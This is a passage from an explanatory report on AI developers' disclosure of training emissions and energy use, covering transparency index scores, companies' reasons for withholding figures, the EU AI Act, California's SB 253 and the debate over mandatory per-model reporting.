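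This follows from the rule that the index scores one flagship per developer, but the study might not have earned the point anyway. The indicator covers emissions from building the model, and the study's total also includes months of answering users' questions, so it doesn't show how much came from training. For the same reason, comparing the 20,400 tons with Meta's 1,999 doesn't show that training Mistral's model emitted ten times as much.

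But the index did not apply the rule evenly. IBM's listed flagship is Granite 3.3, yet it earned both points with energy and carbon answers for Granite 3.0 8B. Leniency may be reasonable for an earlier version from the same series, particularly when the developer names it openly. However, IBM's figures omit any training it did between the two versions, and anyone reading only the scores would not know that.

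### Why most companies say nothing

Companies most often cite commercial secrecy as their reason for withholding information. Anthropic used the same sentence about protecting competitive advantages and intellectual property for 27 of the 100 indicators. Google argued that exact computation figures, combined with other details, could help competitors or attackers work out how it builds its models.

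Companies have some reason to keep their emissions secret from rivals, because anyone who knows a company's emissions and roughly which grid it used can estimate its energy use, and from that its computation. Wan and colleagues also note that developers disclose the least about computation for the models thought to have used the most. This pattern would fit companies that see computing as a competitive advantage, but also companies that are embarrassed by their totals. However, the index asks for only one significant figure, and a developer may report a total that includes experiments, so a rival would learn little about the final run. Secrecy seems a good reason to withhold a detailed breakdown, but a much weaker reason to withhold a rounded total.

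On environmental impact, Google cited the lack of an industry-standard way to report it. Standards are loose, as the three disclosures above show, but Google's own researchers published a workable method in 2021 and urged developers to report their emissions. A company that objects to the available methods can still choose one and describe it, which is all the index requires.

Dependence on cloud providers is at most a partial explanation for nondisclosure. Five of the ten companies that did not disclose emissions (Alibaba, Amazon, DeepSeek, Google and xAI) train on their own clusters. Writer rents its GPUs from Amazon's cloud service and Lambda Labs. It said these providers had not given it information about cleaner energy sources, so it used the national average for its published estimate. AI21 also rents hardware, and it published an estimate in 2024.

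The remaining explanation is that disclosure is a low priority, which is harder to document because few companies would admit it. One company that declined to take part in 2025 told the index's team that it was too busy to prepare a report. Wan and colleagues conclude that differences in how much companies disclose about building their models come largely from organizational choice, since IBM earned every point in that part of the index while Midjourney and Mistral earned none. AI21, Amazon, Google and OpenAI all submitted reports but gave no carbon figure. Meta disclosed its figures without prompting from the index, in the document it published with the model.

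Competitive secrecy probably explains most of the nondisclosure among the largest developers, which have the most to hide from each other. AI21 published its emissions one year but pointed to its suppliers' sustainability programs the next. For companies like this, a lack of pressure to keep reporting seems a more likely explanation than secrecy.

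## What laws require developers to report

Two laws now in force each cover part of what the index scores, but neither makes a developer publish the carbon emitted in training a particular model. The European Union's AI Act makes developers record how much energy a model uses, though only regulators can see the figure. California's SB 253 makes large companies publish only company-wide totals for their carbon emissions. Two US federal bills on AI transparency wouldn't have required developers to publish a model's training emissions either.

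| Rule | Energy or carbon | Per model or per company | Who sees it | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 53 and Annex XI | Energy | Model | Regulators, on request | In force |
| SB 253, direct emissions and purchased energy (Scope 1 and 2) | Carbon | Company | Public | In force, first reports due November 10, 2026 |
| SB 253, suppliers and customers (Scope 3) | Carbon | Company | Public | Paused; an appeals court found it likely unconstitutional |
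| AI Environmental Impacts Act (US, 2024) | Environmental impacts in general | Not fixed | Voluntary reporting | Lapsed in January 2025 |
| AI Foundation Model Transparency Act (US, 2023) | Neither, only computing power | Model | Public | Lapsed in January 2025 |

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act calls foundation models "general-purpose AI models" and the companies that supply them "providers". Under *Article 53*, as published by the European Commission, a provider must keep technical documentation for each model and give it to the Commission's AI Office or a national authority on request. Annex XI sets the minimum contents, which include the "known or estimated energy consumption of the model" in the version that the European Union (2024) adopted. A provider that doesn't know the energy consumption may estimate it from the computation used, much as the index's sample answer does.

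The list includes neither carbon emissions nor the location where the provider trained the model, so a regulator with only the energy figure can't calculate emissions with any confidence. IBM's 757 megawatt-hours, for example, would mean 76 tons on a grid that emits 0.1 kg per kWh and 454 tons on one that emits 0.6 kg.

The public doesn't see even the energy figure. Article 53 makes providers publish a summary of their training data, but authorities must keep the technical documentation confidential. Companies that build products on a model get separate documents, which don't have to include energy use.

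Many open models are exempt from the documentation requirement. To qualify, a provider must release the model under a free and open-source license and publish its parameters, its architecture and information on its use. The exemption doesn't apply to models with "systemic risk", and the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations has it. IBM's Granite 3.0 8B has an open-source license and used about 6% of that computation, so IBM wouldn't have to give the EU even an energy estimate for it. Islam and Zaman's audit found that open developers mostly don't publish this kind of information, which weakens the case for exempting them.

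Providers can show that they comply by following the Code of Practice, a voluntary document from July 2025. Its Model Documentation Form has a space for energy consumption, according to *Energy and resource efficiency* by the Bundesnetzagentur, the German regulator. Providers use the form to report training energy in megawatt-hours, to at least two significant figures, along with the method used. A provider that can't make an estimate because a computing or hardware supplier holds critical information must state what kind of information it lacks. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the code but gave no training emissions in the 2025 index, while Meta published a figure despite refusing to sign.

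The form leaves the method to the provider because the EU hasn't settled on one. Article 53 empowers the Commission to set measurement methods through a delegated act, a detailed rule adopted under an existing law, so that figures become "comparable and verifiable". The Commission has also requested technical standards on energy-efficient model development. As of May 2026, according to the Bundesnetzagentur, nobody had delivered them, so the detailed requirements remained undefined. Digital Watch's *EU consultation closes on AI energy measurement* describes a study for the Commission that could lead to a measurement framework and possibly an "AI energy and emissions label", which would bring carbon into the system for the first time.

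The documentation duty began in August 2025, and a year later the Commission gained the power to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models already on the market when the duty began, including Meta's Llama 4, have until August 2027 to comply. A 2026 package of amendments, the Digital Omnibus, left Article 53 unchanged. Enforcement may not be visible from outside, though, because a developer could comply fully without the public learning anything about its energy use.

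### California's SB 253

California's law requires some companies to report their carbon emissions. According to *Corporate Disclosure of Climate Data* from the California Air Resources Board (CARB), which runs the program, the law applies to companies formed in the United States that do business in California and have total annual revenue above $1 billion. Revenue from outside California counts toward the threshold, and companies must report emissions wherever they occur. The law covers about 2,500 companies, including the big AI developers, according to Marketplace's *How much is AI contributing to climate change?* (2026). The developer Writer is probably too small to be covered. Foreign developers such as Mistral and DeepSeek are not covered unless they have a large enough American subsidiary.

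The first reports were due on November 10, 2026. CARB had originally set a deadline of August 10 but extended it in June so that it could finish the regulation first, according to the law firm Sidley's *SB 253 Update* (2026). The regulation took effect on October 12, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *Climate Disclosure Update* (2026). The day before the November deadline, the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled on a challenge by business groups. That challenge could still undo the whole law.

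The ruling depends on how companies sort their emissions. Scope 1 covers emissions from sources that a company owns or controls, and Scope 2 covers those from the electricity, steam, heating and cooling it buys. Scope 3 covers all other emissions from its supply chain and customers. A developer that trains in its own data center on grid power reports the emissions from that power under Scope 2. If it generates the power with its own gas turbines, those emissions fall under Scope 1. Emissions from manufacturing the chips it buys fall under Scope 3.

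Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains that the Ninth Circuit let the Scope 1 and 2 requirements stand but found that the Scope 3 requirement, due to start in 2027, likely violates the First Amendment. The court treated Scope 1 and 2 figures as commercial speech because they are facts about a company's own operations and matter to investors. States can regulate commercial speech more easily than other speech. Scope 3 figures concern what other companies do, so a company would have to collect them from suppliers or estimate them from averages. The court reasoned that neither method would be accurate enough to justify forcing companies to report the figures.

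This ruling was on a preliminary injunction, so it settles only which side is likely to win. A lower court must now decide whether the Scope 3 requirement can be separated from the rest of SB 253. WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026) warns that if it can't, the Scope 1 and 2 requirements could be struck down too.

### Rented computers and missing reports

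The loss of Scope 3 matters a lot for AI because many developers rent the computers they train on. *AI giants are quiet on climate in sign of post-ESG Wall Street* (Raimonde and Maxwell, 2026) points out that OpenAI and Anthropic could classify emissions from rented data centers as Scope 3. Anthropic, for instance, pays for capacity at Colossus, SpaceX's gas-powered data centers in the Memphis area. SpaceX would report the gas turbines' emissions under Scope 1, but Anthropic could classify its share as Scope 3 and leave it out while the requirement is blocked. SpaceX's total would still include that share, but mixed with emissions from SpaceX's own models.

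Whether this Scope 3 classification is right depends on who controls the equipment. The case for it is good when a developer rents a few servers, but weaker when it takes over a whole building for years. According to WilmerHale, the court described Scope 3 as "diffuse third-party conduct in the value chain". That description fits a supermarket's thousands of suppliers better than a training run that a developer designs and starts on a known cluster.

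It isn't publicly clear whether OpenAI or Anthropic met the November deadline. In August, Anthropic told Raimonde and Maxwell that it was working with Watershed, a carbon accounting company, and OpenAI said it was coordinating with its data center partners. Six days after the deadline, Marketplace reported that neither company had previously published a carbon report, but it didn't say whether either had now filed. CARB has also promised leniency for 2026, allowing companies to base their first reports on the emissions data they were already collecting in December 2024.

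On December 3, the environmental law group ClientEarth and the European research group Leitmotiv filed a complaint about OpenAI with the United Nations' human rights experts. According to Leitmotiv's *Leading AI company OpenAI faces legal action over climate impact* (2026), the groups asked what OpenAI's climate responsibilities are and what information it must share. In *Why OpenAI's Climate Impact is a Human Rights Issue*, Nowak and van Veen (2026) argue on the groups' behalf that OpenAI's silence breaches legal standards that bind companies, including the UN's Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights. However, the Guiding Principles are not binding law, and the experts can't order a company to publish anything. The experts could still support later lawsuits, which Nowak and van Veen mention as an aim.

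Even a complete SB 253 report wouldn't give a figure for one model. Its totals combine a year's emissions from training every model, running failed experiments, answering users' questions and operating offices. Eric Masanet, an environmental scientist at the University of California, Santa Barbara, told Marketplace that most tech companies' reports have no line for AI. To estimate one model's share, a reader would need its energy use or GPU-hours, which SB 253 doesn't require companies to disclose. At most, the total gives an upper limit on the training emissions of a model that the company trained that year in its own data centers.

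The EU's Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive should eventually require companies to report emissions from the computers they rent, because it covers all three scopes. This reporting is also at company level. Raimonde and Maxwell expect the directive to apply to the AI companies by 2029, but the EU has already narrowed and delayed it. In the US, the Securities and Exchange Commission has moved to scrap its own climate disclosure rules.

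### Federal bills and the influence of the index

The AI Environmental Impacts Act, which Senator Edward Markey and colleagues introduced in February 2024, would have required the Environmental Protection Agency to study AI's effects on the environment. It would also have required the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to bring experts together on how to measure those effects and to set up a reporting system. Reporting would have been voluntary for developers.

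The AI Foundation Model Transparency Act, introduced in the House in December 2023, was closer to the index. It would have directed the Federal Trade Commission to write rules on what developers of widely used models must publish. The topics for the commission to consider included the computing power used to train and run a model, but not emissions. Both bills lapsed without passing when that Congress ended in January 2025.

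The House bill appeared two months after the first index, with a similar name and many of the same topics. This suggests that the index may have shaped the bill, but doesn't prove it.

In Europe, draft legislation seems to have influenced the index at first. The European Parliament proposed energy obligations for foundation models in June 2023, four months before the index existed. That same month, Bommasani, Klyman and two colleagues graded ten developers against the Parliament's draft, including its provisions on computing and energy, which the index then covered too.

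The link to the Code of Practice is better documented. Bommasani was a vice-chair of the working group that drafted its transparency chapter. The code's form came out five months before the 2025 index, and both make nearly the same allowance for developers whose suppliers withhold information. The overlap in people probably explains the similarity. This overlap is evidence that the index's researchers helped shape the rules, but not that the index's scores persuaded lawmakers.

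### The arguments over mandatory figures

The main argument for making per-model figures mandatory is that voluntary disclosure hasn't worked. Only three of thirteen companies published one in 2025, and AI21 stopped after a single year. A law would remove companies' fear of being the only one to disclose, and it could require cloud providers to hand over data that their customers can't get. It would also help AI customers. Sasha Luccioni, who led the BLOOM study, told Raimonde and Maxwell that people who want to choose AI with sustainability in mind are "flying blind".

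Some evidence suggests that mandatory reporting also cuts emissions. According to WilmerHale, the Ninth Circuit credited studies that found reductions of about 7% to 8% where companies had to report Scope 1 and 2 emissions. But those results are for company totals, which investors read, and don't show that publishing a figure for each model would have the same effect.

Cost doesn't seem to be a serious obstacle for large developers estimating their emissions. IBM and Writer each needed only a few multiplications, and the EU already requires the energy figure for most commercial models. Measuring actual power draw or tracing emissions from chip manufacturing would cost more. A threshold based on computation could exempt small developers.

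Secrecy is a more reasonable concern. The EU deals with it by keeping the energy figure confidential, but that gives up the public pressure that disclosure is supposed to create. A law could instead require developers to publish a rounded total, as the index accepts.

The lack of an agreed method is also a problem. Maura Hodge of the accounting firm KPMG told Raimonde and Maxwell that there is no standardized way yet to measure emissions from training or from AI hardware. A law that required a number without specifying the method would produce figures as hard to compare as the three in the 2025 index. That is a reason to write a method into the law rather than wait for one to emerge. Amazon's sustainability chief, Kara Hurst, says in Axios' *AI boom puts Big Tech's transparency to the test* that the company would "love to see" a single standard, but companies have little reason to agree on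 one without a deadline.

The objection that company totals matter more than per-model figures is mostly right. Leitmotiv estimates that OpenAI's emissions from 2026 to 2030 could total 115.78 million tons, or about 23 million tons a year, while Meta reported 1,999 tons for training two models. Leitmotiv's comparison with Norway and Ireland sets OpenAI's five-year total against one year of their emissions. Even if the estimate is far too high, the emissions from one final training run are tiny by comparison. A company could also report a low figure for one model while doing most of its work on another, as Meta's omission of Behemoth shows. If lawmakers could require only one figure, the company total would be better, provided it included rented computers. But a total can't show whether a developer is training more efficiently or just growing, and a per-model figure would cost little extra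 to report.

In the United States, a per-model mandate would also face the free-speech argument. Emissions from a developer's own machines are facts about its own operations, like the Scope 1 and 2 figures that the Ninth Circuit accepted, but it's less obvious that an investor needs this figure for a single model. For rented machines, a developer could argue that the emissions are Scope 3 and that a state can't make it report them. A law that asked for GPU-hours and the data center's location might avoid this argument, because the developer can report both without estimating anyone else's emissions.
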